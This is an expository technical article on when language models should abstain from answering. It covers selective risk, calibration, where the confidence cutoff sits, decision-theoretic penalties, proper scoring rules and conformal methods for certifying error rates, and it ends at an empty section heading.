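# Abstention in language models: a cutoff trained into the weights or a confidence cutoff set at the time of use

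## The decision to answer or abstain, and where its cutoff can sit

A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text how to produce text, including answers to questions. It will usually answer even when it did not learn the relevant fact in training, and a wrong answer can read as fluently as a right one. Abstention means that the system instead replies "I don't know", or something similar, because its answer would probably be wrong.

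Researchers often use "abstention" more broadly. *Know Your Limits*, a survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), defines it as any refusal to answer and groups the reasons under the query (it is ambiguous, or nobody could know the answer), the model's knowledge, and human values. Refusing to help with a crime falls under human values and has little to do with the chance of giving a correct answer. In the narrower sense of declining because an answer would probably be wrong, the decision depends only on that chance, so the system needs a cutoff *t*, a probability of being correct above which it answers and below which it abstains. The developer who trains the model, the operator who builds a product on it, or the user who asks the question might set *t*.

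The decision to answer or abstain is much older than language models. In pattern recognition, which sorts inputs such as handwritten characters into classes, abstaining is called the reject option, and Chow analysed it in papers of 1957 and 1970. The later paper, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), describes an optimum rule, which is to reject an input when the probability of its most likely class falls below a threshold. For a given error rate, no other rule rejects fewer inputs. This result requires knowing the underlying probabilities exactly, and nobody knows them for a language model. In *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) adopted the term "selective classification" and asked what a learner can guarantee without that knowledge. They describe the system as a pair of functions, one that produces an answer and one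 that determines whether to release it. Even with noise-free data, the guarantees have limits. For one common family of classifiers, they construct a case in which a learner must reject every input to ensure zero errors.

### Ten questions and two cutoffs

Suppose a system drafts answers to ten questions and gives each a confidence score, meant to be the probability that the answer is right. Someone then checks the answers. The table ranks the questions from highest to lowest confidence. Its last two columns show the result of placing the cutoff just below each row, so that the system answers that question and all those above it.

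| Question | Confidence | Answer | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | right | 10% | 0% |
| 2 | 0.96 | right | 20% | 0% |
| 3 | 0.94 | wrong | 30% | 33% |
| 4 | 0.93 | right | 40% | 25% |
| 5 | 0.91 | right | 50% | 20% |
| 6 | 0.80 | right | 60% | 17% |
| 7 | 0.72 | wrong | 70% | 29% |
| 8 | 0.60 | wrong | 80% | 37.5% |
| 9 | 0.35 | right | 90% | 33% |
| 10 | 0.20 | wrong | 100% | 40% |

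Coverage is the share of questions that the system answers. Selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. At a cutoff of 0.5, the system answers eight of ten questions and gets three wrong, so coverage is 80% and selective risk is 3/8, or 37.5%. At a cutoff of 0.9, it answers five and gets one wrong, so coverage falls to 50% and selective risk to 20%. The stricter cutoff removes two wrong answers and one correct one.

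The marginal error rate divides the same errors by all ten questions, abstentions included. It is 30% at the cutoff of 0.5 and 10% at 0.9, and it always equals coverage multiplied by selective risk. A patient who has received an answer needs the selective risk, which *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) describes as the risk of a "silent" failure in a prediction that the system has accepted. A manager who counts the day's mistakes may care more about the marginal rate, and some conformal methods (statistical procedures that choose a cutoff from labelled data) bound that rate. But abstaining more often can lower the marginal rate without making the answers more reliable. If the system in the example tossed a coin before each question and abstained on heads, its marginal error rate would fall from 40% to about 20%, while its answers would be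 as unreliable as before. A claim of "under 10% errors" therefore means little unless it states the denominator. A system that never answers has a marginal error rate of zero, and its selective risk is undefined, as Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) note in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*

Plotting selective risk against coverage for the ten rows gives a risk-coverage curve. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) constructs the curve this way, with one point per item, and summarises it by the average of the selective risks, known as the area under the curve. Here the average is about 0.23, and lower is better. The curve is ragged because one confident mistake, on question 3, has a large effect among so few answers. For these ten questions, a cutoff of 0.75 would have been better than 0.9, giving more coverage (60%) and less risk (17%). But we know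 this only in hindsight, and it might not hold for another ten questions. In practice, one picks the cutoff on a calibration set, a batch of labelled questions held out for the purpose, and hopes that later questions resemble it.

How well any cutoff works depends on two properties of the score. One is calibration, the agreement between confidence and the observed frequency of correct answers: of the answers that carry 90% confidence, 90% should be right. The scores in the table run too high. The five answers above 0.9 have an average confidence of 0.94, and four of the five are right; over all ten the average is 0.74, against 60% right. (Ten questions are far too few to establish miscalibration in a real system.)

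The other property is discrimination, or how well the score ranks right answers above wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. The six right and four wrong answers form 24 right-wrong pairs, and the right answer scores higher in 18 of them, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random scores would give about 0.5. A perfect ranking would give 1, and the system could then answer six of the ten questions without a mistake.

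A score can rank answers well without being well calibrated, or the reverse. Halving every score in the table leaves the ranking, the AUROC and the curve unchanged, but a cutoff of 0.9 then lets nothing through, and recovering the same five answers takes a cutoff of 0.45. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) states the general result that no strictly increasing transformation of the scores changes selective accuracy. Conversely, a score of 0.6 on every answer would be perfectly calibrated on these ten questions but useless for choosing among them. An operator who finds the cutoff by trial on labelled questions can therefore tolerate poor calibration, but one who sets it to 0.9 and expects nine answers in ten to be right cannot.

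### Where a confidence score comes from

Several measures from a language model can serve as the score. The one that takes the least computation is the token probability. A model writes in short pieces of text called tokens and computes a probability for each possible next one, so the probabilities along an answer provide a score with no extra computation. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, point out that this score measures uncertainty about wording as well as about the claim, and that when an answer can be phrased in many ways, each phrasing may have a low probability.

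*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) defines two signals that avoid this. P(True) is the probability the model assigns to "True" when shown a proposed answer and asked whether it is true or false. P(IK), short for "I know", is the probability that the model will answer a given question correctly, without reference to any particular answer. Kadavath and colleagues usually compute it with a small classifier on top of the model.

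Stated confidence is what the model writes when asked how sure it is, such as "61%" or "medium". Agreement among samples is how often the same answer comes back when the model is asked the same question several times, with some randomness in its output. According to *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025), the intuition is that a confident model should produce stable answers, though a model can also repeat the same mistake every time. Finally, one can train a separate scorer on questions and candidate answers labeled right or wrong, as Terven and colleagues do, without changing the model that writes the answers.

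Stated confidence and agreement need only the model's text, so an operator who rents a model over the internet can use both. The operator can use token probabilities, and P(True) as defined above, only if the developer exposes the model's probabilities.

### One question under three arrangements

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) divides the decision to answer or abstain into two stages, a scheme borrowed from research on human and animal decisions. Confidence arises along with an answer, and a policy then compares that confidence with a threshold. The comparison can take place in the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), in its response to an instruction, or in software outside the model.

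*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) includes the question "What does PGGB stand for?" One correct answer is the Production Guild of Great Britain. Suppose a model gives this answer in six tries out of ten and makes one up in the other four.

**Trained-in cutoff.** *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) describes one way to train a cutoff into the weights. The researchers sample ten responses to each training question, treat the share of correct ones as the model's confidence, and choose a threshold. If the confidence reaches the threshold, they pair the question with a correct answer from the model itself; otherwise, they pair it with a fixed refusal. Fine-tuning, a further round of training on these examples, teaches the model to answer or refuse new questions in the same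 way. The PGGB question would be paired with its answer at a threshold of 0.5, but with the refusal at 1.0, the strictest setting and the one Cheng and colleagues mostly use. Each threshold produces a different dataset, so changing it means training a different model.

Reinforcement learning can also set the cutoff during training. The model earns a reward for a correct answer, nothing for abstaining and a fixed penalty for an error. The size of the penalty determines the cutoff. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, observe that each penalty gives only one operating point, or combination of coverage and risk. Moving to another requires retraining the model or choosing a different one, which in practice falls to the developer, or to an operator with the weights and the means to fine-tune them. A user who would accept a 60% guess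 at PGGB cannot change the cutoff to get one.

A **stated cutoff** is written in the prompt. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes the wording "Answer only if you are > t confident", followed by the points for right answers, mistakes and "I don't know". With *t* at 0.5, the model in the example should answer with the Production Guild, and with *t* at 0.9 it should abstain. An operator can put the line in the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation, and a user can add it to a single question. Changing the cutoff only requires editing that line.

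Neither of them can enforce it, however, because the model has to make the comparison itself and nobody outside sees a score. If its internal confidence in a wrong expansion of PGGB is 0.95, an instruction to abstain below 0.9 will not prevent the mistake, so this arrangement depends more on calibration than one in which the operator tunes a cutoff by trial. Developers can train the model to follow the stated number. Cheng and colleagues also fine-tune on all their datasets at once, with a confidence level written before each question, and He and colleagues vary the target in the prompt during reinforcement learning. This training puts the ability to follow a cutoff in the weights, but the prompt still supplies its value.

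**External cutoff.** The model always drafts an answer to the PGGB question, and one of the signals above gives the draft a score, say 0.6. Ordinary software then applies a rule, such as that of Terven and colleagues, which releases the answer if the score exceeds the cutoff and otherwise returns "I don't know". The operator can change the cutoff by editing one number, and can set a stricter cutoff for some customers than for others while using the same model. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) traces a risk-coverage curve by varying such a cutoff from 0 to 1. Users can also set the cutoff if the operator gives them a control for it or shows them the score.

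According to He and colleagues, a drawback of this flexible design is that it needs a decision rule outside the model and, for many methods, a separate calibrator or a held-out calibration set. Measuring agreement among samples also multiplies the number of calls to the model.

### One bit or a score

A bare "I don't know" shows only that the system's confidence fell below somebody's cutoff. The reader cannot tell whether the confidence was 0.59 or 0.05, or what answer the system would have given. Similarly, if the system in the ten-question example answers eight questions under a cutoff of 0.5 but gives no scores, a more cautious reader cannot tell which five would have passed at 0.9.

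At a conference on optical character recognition, some participants submitted a file with a 0 or 1 for each character to show whether it was accepted or rejected, while most supplied a confidence between 0 and 1. Geist and Wilkinson (1992) explain in *OCR Error Rate Versus Rejection Rate for Isolated Handprint Characters* that one file of confidences is enough to draw the entire curve of errors against rejections, whereas a file of zeros and ones gives only one point, so drawing the curve takes many such files.

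The same asymmetry appears when an operator adds an external cutoff to a model already trained to abstain. The operator can make the combined system stricter by withholding more of the model's answers, but can't make it more lenient than the model itself, because when the model replies "I don't know" there is no draft answer to release. An external cutoff has its full range only if the model always produces an answer, even one the user doesn't see.

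The choice of score also limits where the cutoff can sit. Sun, Sun and Geng (2026), in *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification*, note that all cases with the same score must pass or fail together, so a score with only a few distinct values offers only a few operating points, however well it ranks. Suppose the system in the example used two phrases, "very sure" for everything above 0.9 and "fairly sure" for the rest. The operator could then answer five questions or all ten, but could not choose the better point at 60% coverage. Recalibration does not help, because it relabels the two levels without adding any. Asking the model several times and combining the replies can add the missing levels, but it requires extra calls.

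## What decision theory says about one cutoff for many uses

The right cutoff depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *L* points. An answer with probability *p* of being correct then earns *p* − *L*(1 − *p*) on average. This is better than abstaining when *p* exceeds *L*/(1 + *L*), so that fraction is the cutoff *t*. Conversely, choosing a cutoff *t* implies a penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*).

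| Error penalty *L* | Cutoff *t* | Average score for giving the 60% answer about PGGB |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.75 | −0.6 |
| 9 | 0.9 | −3 |
| 99 | 0.99 | −39 |

The penalty is the number of correct answers needed to make up for one mistake. It rises steeply as the cutoff approaches 1, and moving the cutoff from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies it by eleven.

A cutoff applies to the least certain answer the system releases, and the other answers are safer. He and colleagues show that, under ideal conditions, accuracy among answered questions is at least *t* and usually higher. If *p* ranges evenly from 0 to 1, a cutoff of 0.9 releases answers that are 95% right on average. An operator who wants 90% accuracy overall could then set the cutoff at 0.8, but one who will not accept any answer with more than a 10% chance of error needs 0.9.

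Rewarding abstention has the same effect as penalising errors. If a correct answer scores 1, abstaining *t* and a wrong answer 0, answering has the higher expected score when *p* exceeds *t*, as before. Subtracting *t* from all three scores and dividing by 1 − *t* gives the earlier scores of 1, 0 and −*L*. Kalai and colleagues prefer the reward version because it is easier to understand. For example, if abstaining earns 75% credit, one should guess only when more than 75% likely to be right.

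A third version gives 1 − *t* for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −*t* for a wrong answer. It is the first version multiplied by 1 − *t*, so the decision stays the same. The average score for answering is *p* − *t*, which simplifies the calculations below.

### Why right-or-wrong grading never favours abstaining

Most tests of language models correspond to the first row of the table. They give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for everything else, so "I don't know" scores the same as a mistake. Kalai and colleagues prove that under this scoring, abstaining is never the best response, however uncertain the test-taker is.

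The proof treats uncertainty about the answer as uncertainty about which responses the grader will accept. Every possible grader accepts at least one response that is not an abstention, so the chances of acceptance for all such responses add up to at least 1. Since the number of plausible responses is finite, at least one has a chance above zero, and its expected score beats the zero for abstaining. For an unknown birthday, some date must have at least a 1 in 366 chance, so even a nearly blind guess scores better on average than abstaining. The proof assumes that a substantive correct answer exists, so it does not cover questions to which the right reply is that nobody knows.

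The penalty for wrong answers can change which of two models ranks higher. On SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions, Kalai and colleagues found that OpenAI's o4-mini gave 20.6% correct and 76.8% wrong answers, while OpenAI's GPT-5-mini gave 16.0% correct and 20.8% wrong answers and abstained on the rest. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy alone, but GPT-5-mini ranks higher at any error penalty above about 0.08. At a penalty of 1, GPT-5-mini scores −0.05 and o4-mini −0.56, both below the score of zero that a model would get by always abstaining. Kalai and colleagues also examined ten influential evaluations and found that only one gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and that credit was minimal.

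### The cost of someone else's cutoff

Replacing zero with another fixed penalty removes the incentive to guess at everything, but it suits only the operators who face that penalty. Suppose a developer trains the cutoff *s* into a model, an operator needs *t*, and *p* ranges evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. The model makes the wrong decision only on questions with *p* between *s* and *t*. The loss from each wrong decision is the distance between *p* and *t*, which shrinks from |*t* − *s*| at *s* to zero at *t*. The average loss per question is therefore the area of a triangle, (*t* − *s*)²/2.

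When *s* = 0.5 and *t* = 0.9, the model scores −0.075 per question, while the ideal policy scores 0.005. When *s* = 0.9 and *t* = 0.5, the model scores 0.045 and the ideal policy scores 0.125. The table shows these four results for a thousand questions, with a correct answer worth 1 point.

| Policy | Right | Wrong | Total at *L* = 1 (*t* = 0.5) | Total at *L* = 9 (*t* = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
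| Cutoff 0.5 | 375 | 125 | 250 | −750 |
| Cutoff 0.9 | 95 | 5 | 90 | 50 |
| Never answer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The formula gives a loss of 0.08 in both directions, but the losses are equal only in the formula's units, in which a correct answer is worth 0.5 to the lenient operator and 0.1 to the strict one. Measured in correct answers, the strict operator loses 800 per thousand questions and the lenient one loses 160.

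A model that is too strict for its operator withholds useful answers but is never worse than a model that never answers, while one that is too lenient can be much worse. With a cutoff of 0.5, a model's answers are right 75% of the time on average, so every operator who needs more than 75% accuracy would be better off with a model that never answers.

A compromise cutoff does not remove the problem. If half the operators need 0.5 and half need 0.9, the cutoff with the smallest average loss is 0.7, and the operators who need 0.9 still score below zero (−0.015). In general, the best single cutoff under these assumptions is the mean of the cutoffs that operators need, and the remaining average loss is half their variance. The best compromise also depends on the units of the score. If a correct answer is worth the same to everyone, it moves from 0.7 to 0.83, because the strict operators' mistakes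 then weigh more.

The choice of cutoff matters more when more questions fall between the possible cutoffs. If a model's *p* were nearly always close to 0 or 1, few questions would fall between 0.5 and 0.9, and nearly any cutoff would work.

### One honest number for every cutoff

The alternative is to train the model to report a confidence *c* and let each operator compare it with their own *t*. If *c* equals *p*, every operator gets the ideal decision from the same model. If it does not, only operators whose cutoff lies between *c* and *p* make the wrong decision. When the model reports 0.9 for its answer about PGGB, which has a 60% chance of being correct, an operator with a cutoff of 0.75 wrongly releases the answer, but operators with cutoffs of 0.5 and 0.95 still decide correctly.

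Operators use different cutoffs, but training needs a single score for the reported confidence. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, obtain this score by averaging the threshold reward over all cutoffs. The calculation here uses the scores above and assumes that cutoffs are distributed uniformly between 0 and 1. A system that reports confidence *c* answers at every cutoff below *c* and abstains at every cutoff above it.

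- If the answer is right, it earns 1 − *t* at each cutoff below *c*. The average is the integral of 1 − *t* from 0 to *c*, which is *c* − *c*²/2.
- If the answer is wrong, it earns −*t* at each of those cutoffs, and the integral is −*c*²/2.

Weighting these results by *p* and 1 − *p* gives an expected score of *pc* − *c*²/2. This equals *p*²/2 − (*c* − *p*)²/2, so the model does best by reporting its true chance of being right, *c* = *p*. Reporting any other value lowers the expected score by (*c* − *p*)²/2. This loss has the same form as the mismatch loss, which came from applying a wrong cutoff to varying probabilities. Here, a wrong probability is compared with varying cutoffs.

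A scoring rule is proper if an honest report has the best expected score, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse one. The best-known example is the Brier score, the squared difference between the reported probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Doubling the averaged reward gives 1 − (1 − *c*)² for a right answer and −*c*² for a wrong one, which is the outcome minus the Brier score.

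In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) use this reward in reinforcement learning. They prove that a model maximises its expected reward by giving the answer most likely to be correct and stating its honest confidence in it. Some other proper scoring rules don't always favour the answer most likely to be correct. If the logarithm of the probability assigned to the actual outcome replaces the Brier term, an answer with a 50% chance of being correct, given with 50% confidence, earns 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0.

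Schervish (1989), in *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors*, gave a method of comparing forecasters that includes every proper scoring rule, and every simple choice between two actions, as special cases. Levinstein (2017), in *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility*, explains Schervish's theorem using the decision whether to carry an umbrella. Carrying one is worthwhile if the chance of rain exceeds some cutoff, which depends on how unpleasant it is to get wet or to carry an umbrella for nothing. Someone who does not know which decisions they will face can value a forecast by averaging its losses over possible cutoffs, weighting each by how likely it is to arise and how much is at stake. Any such weighting yields a proper scoring rule, which is strictly proper if almost every cutoff has some weight. Conversely, apart from some uninteresting exceptions, every proper scoring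 rule arises from such a weighting.

Equal weights on all cutoffs *t* give the Brier score. Weights proportional to 1/(*t*(1 − *t*)), which are largest near 0 and 1, give the logarithmic score. An honest report is best under both, so the choice makes no difference for a perfect forecaster. Real forecasters are imperfect, and Loveday, Taggart and Khanarmuei (2023), in *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts*, warn that different proper scores may rank the same weather forecasts differently. They give the example of a city that cancels its fireworks if the chance of a thunderstorm exceeds 60%. A farmer or an airport would choose a different cutoff, but all three can use the same published probability.

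For language models, too, a training score assumes something about whose cutoffs matter. The choice of units makes no difference at a single cutoff, but it affects how much each cutoff counts when scores are averaged across cutoffs. If a correct answer is worth 1 at every cutoff, the uniform average puts far more weight on strict operators, and the score for a wrong answer falls without limit as the cutoff *c* approaches 1.

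The formulas also show how accurate a confidence score must be to beat a fixed cutoff. If both *p* and the operators' cutoffs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the best fixed cutoff, 0.5, loses an average of 1/24 of a point per question. Reported confidence loses as much only if its typical error (the root mean square of *c* − *p*) reaches about 0.29, which is the error from reporting 0.5 on every question. So when operators' needs vary this widely, even a mediocre score is better than a perfectly applied fixed cutoff. But if all operators need a cutoff of about 0.9, one trained at 0.9 loses almost nothing, and a score has to be accurate around that value to compete.

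### Where the assumptions matter

Once a model has written an answer, that answer is either right or wrong, so, as Damani and colleagues point out, the probability *p* that it is right can only describe uncertainty given limited information or computation. A score based on better information will assign different probabilities to the same answers. *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* (2025) states that acting on calibrated forecasts is never worse than acting on the overall average, whatever the gains and losses. An operator who applies a cutoff *t* to any calibrated score, however uninformative, therefore does at least as well as one who always answers or never answers. Among answers with confidence *c* above *t*, a share *c* is right, so each group earns *c* − *t* on average, which is positive. An overconfident score doesn't guarantee this. If answers marked 0.9 are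 right 75% of the time, an operator with a cutoff of 0.85 loses an average of 0.1 on each one.

**Answers that are simply right or wrong.** Kalai and colleagues classify replies as correct, incorrect or abstaining. They call this division deliberately simple, and it does not handle a reply such as "I would guess...". They also observe that a made-up acronym does less harm than a wrong capacity limit for an elevator, and that overstating the limit is worse than a small mistake in a student's revision. When the possible errors differ this much, *p* alone is not enough to decide whether to answer, because the penalty also depends on which error is likely. For long answers, Wu and colleagues note that replacing one step of a mathematical solution with "I don't know" often leaves the rest incoherent, so they propose showing the whole solution and highlighting the doubtful steps.

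The formula gives abstaining a value of zero, but abstaining may help if it leads to a referral to a specialist, or do harm if it causes a delay. If abstaining is worth *A*, the cutoff becomes (*A* + *L*)/(1 + *L*). When the penalty *L* is 9, the cutoff falls from 0.9 to 0.8 if *A* is −1 and rises to 0.95 if *A* is 0.5. Kalai and colleagues note that OpenAI's guidelines for its models only rank a correct answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one. That ranking is compatible with any cutoff strictly between 0 and 1.

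Small errors in the penalty can matter when the cutoff is high. In the table above, the cutoff of 0.9 produced 95 right answers and 5 wrong ones. If the correct penalty for a mistake is 19 rather than 9, those five mistakes cancel the entire benefit of the 95 right answers.

The argument for reported confidence treats the model's answers as fixed and varies only the decision to release them. According to Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) in *Honesty over Accuracy*, a confidence cutoff leads to the same decisions as training with the matching penalty if the candidate answers do not change, the confidence is calibrated, and the cutoff follows from the penalty. They argue that models trained with different penalties violate the first condition because they learn different ways of answering. For example, a model that loses nine points for a mistake might learn to check its arithmetic. A cutoff applied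 to a model that doesn't check could withhold wrong answers but not correct them.

This is the best theoretical argument for a trained-in cutoff. A model also has limited capacity, and a strictly proper score rewards it for distinguishing a 10% chance from a 30% chance, which doesn't help an operator who needs 90%. One can restrict the average to a plausible range of cutoffs. According to *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025), the resulting rule is proper but not strictly proper, so honesty is still optimal but differences outside the range no longer affect the score.

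Training on a penalty may also fail to produce the cutoff that the formula predicts. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* that, under certain conditions, reinforcement learning drifts towards refusing everything. A model has to answer questions to learn that answering can earn points. If answering every question would lose points on average, training first lowers the answer rate on all questions, even those the model can solve, because they share parameters. As the answer rate approaches zero, so does the learning signal that could raise it again. The usual safeguard, a penalty for moving away from the original model, fades at the same rate. The proof covers only simplified policies, not ordinary language models, though Che and colleagues also observed the collapse in a small language model.

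A common training method can also distort the cutoff. It samples a group of responses to each question and divides their scores by the group's standard deviation. If one response is an answer and all the others abstain, this division cancels the size of the penalty, so a mistake counts the same at *L* = 9 as at *L* = 1. The effective cutoff then moves to 0.5, whatever cutoff the developer intended. He et al. derive a similar cancellation for any group with only two distinct scores and remove it by dropping the division. Che et al. instead recommend training the model to report its confidence and applying the cutoff afterwards.

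Decision theory alone therefore cannot determine which arrangement loses less in practice. That depends on the error in a real model's confidence, how widely operators' cutoffs vary, and how much a penalty improves the answers themselves. It also depends on how people use the reported confidence. The argument assumes that they compare it correctly with their own cutoff, but Kalai and colleagues suggest that withholding a doubtful answer may be better when users disregard low-confidence warnings. The formula also takes *L* as given. An operator who pays for each referral and a patient who bears the harm of a mistake can assign it different values, and maximising the expected score does not determine whose value to use.

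## Choosing a cutoff from labelled data with a statistical guarantee

The cutoff from decision theory applies to the true probability *p*, which operators never see. The confidence scores they use instead may be too high or too low, so they need questions with known answers to learn which errors a given cutoff lets through. Several methods for choosing a cutoff use such questions to guarantee a bound on an error rate for future questions. The methods differ in which error rate they bound, and nearly all require future questions to resemble the labelled ones.

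### From a raw score to a cutoff

To build a calibration set, the operator collects questions like those users will ask, runs the model on them and marks each draft answer right or wrong. These questions should play no part in training the model or tuning its prompt, because the model would otherwise do better on them than on new ones.

An optional second step, recalibration, replaces each raw score with a better estimate of the probability that the answer is right. Temperature scaling converts the score to log-odds, divides by a constant fitted to the calibration set, and converts back. A constant of 2 turns 0.9 into 0.75 but leaves 0.5 unchanged, and no constant can move a score across 0.5. Logistic recalibration, also called Platt scaling, adds a second constant to all the log-odds, so it can move scores across 0.5. Isotonic regression instead fits a step function that never decreases.

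*Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (Shen, 2026) compared three methods of recalibrating the stated confidence of eleven small open models. Gemma3-1B answered only 25.5% of a set of school science questions correctly but nearly always stated high confidence. The average gap between its confidence and its accuracy was 0.687. Temperature scaling reduced the gap to 0.262 and logistic recalibration reduced it to 0.030. Isotonic regression did about as well as logistic recalibration, but across all the models it merged an average of 20 distinct confidence levels into about five, which leaves fewer places to put a cutoff.

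Recalibration alone does not guarantee an error rate. Suppose 30 calibration questions have a recalibrated score above 0.9, and 28 of the answers are right. The observed error rate is 7%, but a true rate of almost 20% would produce two or fewer errors about one time in twenty. Recalibration also does not improve a poor ranking. After logistic recalibration, the average gap for another of Shen's models, Qwen2.5-3B, was only 0.015 on the science questions. But its AUROC was 0.554, barely better than chance, and Shen could not certify any cutoff that would keep its selective risk below 20%.

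The third step is to choose the cutoff by a rule that allows for sampling error. Such rules use only the ranking, so they also work on raw scores. The last step is to monitor the system after launch. The operator labels a random sample of new questions, including some on which the system abstained, and checks whether the error rate still meets the target. The operator can also detect a change in coverage without labels, which can be an early sign that the questions have changed.

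### A limit on wrong answers among all questions

Conformal risk control, a method of Angelopoulos and colleagues (2024), limits the marginal error rate. For each possible cutoff, the operator counts the calibration questions that the system would answer wrongly. The rule picks the most permissive cutoff for which

(errors + 1)/(*n* + 1) ≤ α,

where *n* is the number of calibration questions and α is the target. With *n* = 1,000 and α = 0.05, the rule allows 49 errors, because 50/1,001 is just under 5% and 51/1,001 is over. In the earlier ten-question example, a target of 0.3 allows two errors, so the system answers the top seven questions and stops before its third mistake.

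The guarantee assumes that the calibration questions and the next question are exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order, so any of the calibration questions could just as easily have been the next one. Independent draws from one unchanging source meet this condition, but it fails when a cutoff is calibrated on exam questions and then used on questions from patients.

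To see why the rule works, suppose the next question were already labelled. The operator could then choose the most permissive cutoff at which at most a fraction α of all *n* + 1 questions are answered wrongly. By exchangeability, the next question would have at most an α chance of being answered wrongly at that cutoff. In practice, the operator doesn't know the label and counts the question as an error, which is where the extra 1 comes from. The operator's actual cutoff is therefore at least as strict as the one chosen with the label. As Gu, Partovi Nia and colleagues (2026) point out in *Pause and Reflect*, raising the cutoff only turns answers into abstentions, so it never adds an error.

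The resulting bound holds on average over possible calibration sets and future questions. With *n* = 1,000 and α = 0.05, the true error rate at the chosen cutoff typically varies by about 0.7 percentage points from one calibration set to another, and it exceeds 5% nearly half the time. An operator who wants 95% confidence that the true error rate at the chosen cutoff is at most 5% must allow only about 38 errors in the calibration set, instead of 49.

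The bound is also a loose guide to the error rate among the answers users receive, because it limits wrong answers as a share of all problems, including those the system declines. When Gu and colleagues set a 10% target for Qwen3-8B on hard competition mathematics, this marginal error rate was 9.4%, but the system answered 55% of the problems, so about 17% of its answers were wrong.

### A limit on wrong answers among the answers given

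The last step of the proof fails for selective risk, because a stricter cutoff can increase that risk. In the ten-question example, moving the cutoff from just below question 6 to just below question 3 removes three right answers and no wrong ones, so selective risk rises from 17% to 33%. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) disproves an earlier calibration rule's guarantee by constructing a case in which, for this reason, the true selective risk is 20.8% against a target of 20%.

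The exact binomial bound, also called the Clopper-Pearson bound, is a common way to put an upper limit on the error rate at a given cutoff. If the cutoff is fixed in advance and the questions are independent and come from one source, the number of errors among the answered questions follows a binomial distribution. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which the observed number of errors or fewer would occur 5% of the time. If there are no errors among *n* answers, the bound is the rate *r* that satisfies (1 − *r*)ⁿ = 0.05. Showing with 95% confidence that the error rate is at most 1% therefore takes 299 answers without an error, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just below 0.05.

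| Selective risk to certify with 95% confidence | Answers needed with no errors | With one error | With two errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

Abstentions do not count towards these totals. At 50% coverage, 299 answers take about 600 labelled questions.

The table assumes that the operator tests one cutoff. Trying many and keeping the best favours cutoffs that did well on the calibration set by chance. The simplest correction divides the permitted 5% chance of failure equally among the cutoffs. Shen applied it with 200 calibration questions for each combination of model and task. At a target of 20%, three of the 22 combinations received a certified cutoff, and at 10% none did. One of the three was the largest model, Qwen2.5-14B, on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, where it answered 43.6% of new questions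 with a selective risk of 14.2%.

### When users can move the cutoff

Suppose an operator gives users a slider with 20 positions and certifies each position separately with 95% confidence. If the failures were independent, the chance that at least one certificate is wrong would be 64%. Users who choose the most permissive certified position are especially likely to pick one whose certificate is wrong. They need a guarantee that covers all the positions at once.

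Dividing the 5% failure probability by 20 gives bounds that cover all 20 cutoffs at once. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) proves that when each of *K* preset cutoffs has a bound with failure probability δ/*K*, all the bounds hold together with probability at least 1 − δ. A user can then switch among the cutoffs for any reason, even after seeing the bounds. Certifying an error rate of at most 1% at one cutoff takes 597 answers without an error instead of 299, so covering 20 cutoffs takes about twice as much data as covering one.

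Another procedure tests the cutoffs from strictest to most permissive, each at the full 5% instead of a share of it, and stops at the first failure. Kotte (2026) uses it in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* With 95% confidence, every cutoff that passed meets the target, so an operator could offer all of them. But the guarantee is the same for each, for example "at most 10% wrong". To know how much safer the strictest cutoff is, a user needs a separate bound for each cutoff.

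The guarantee from conformal risk control still holds at any cutoff stricter than the one the rule chose, because a stricter cutoff cannot raise the marginal error rate. A stricter cutoff may still raise selective risk, however, and the guarantee does not extend to more permissive cutoffs.

### Conformal abstention since 2024

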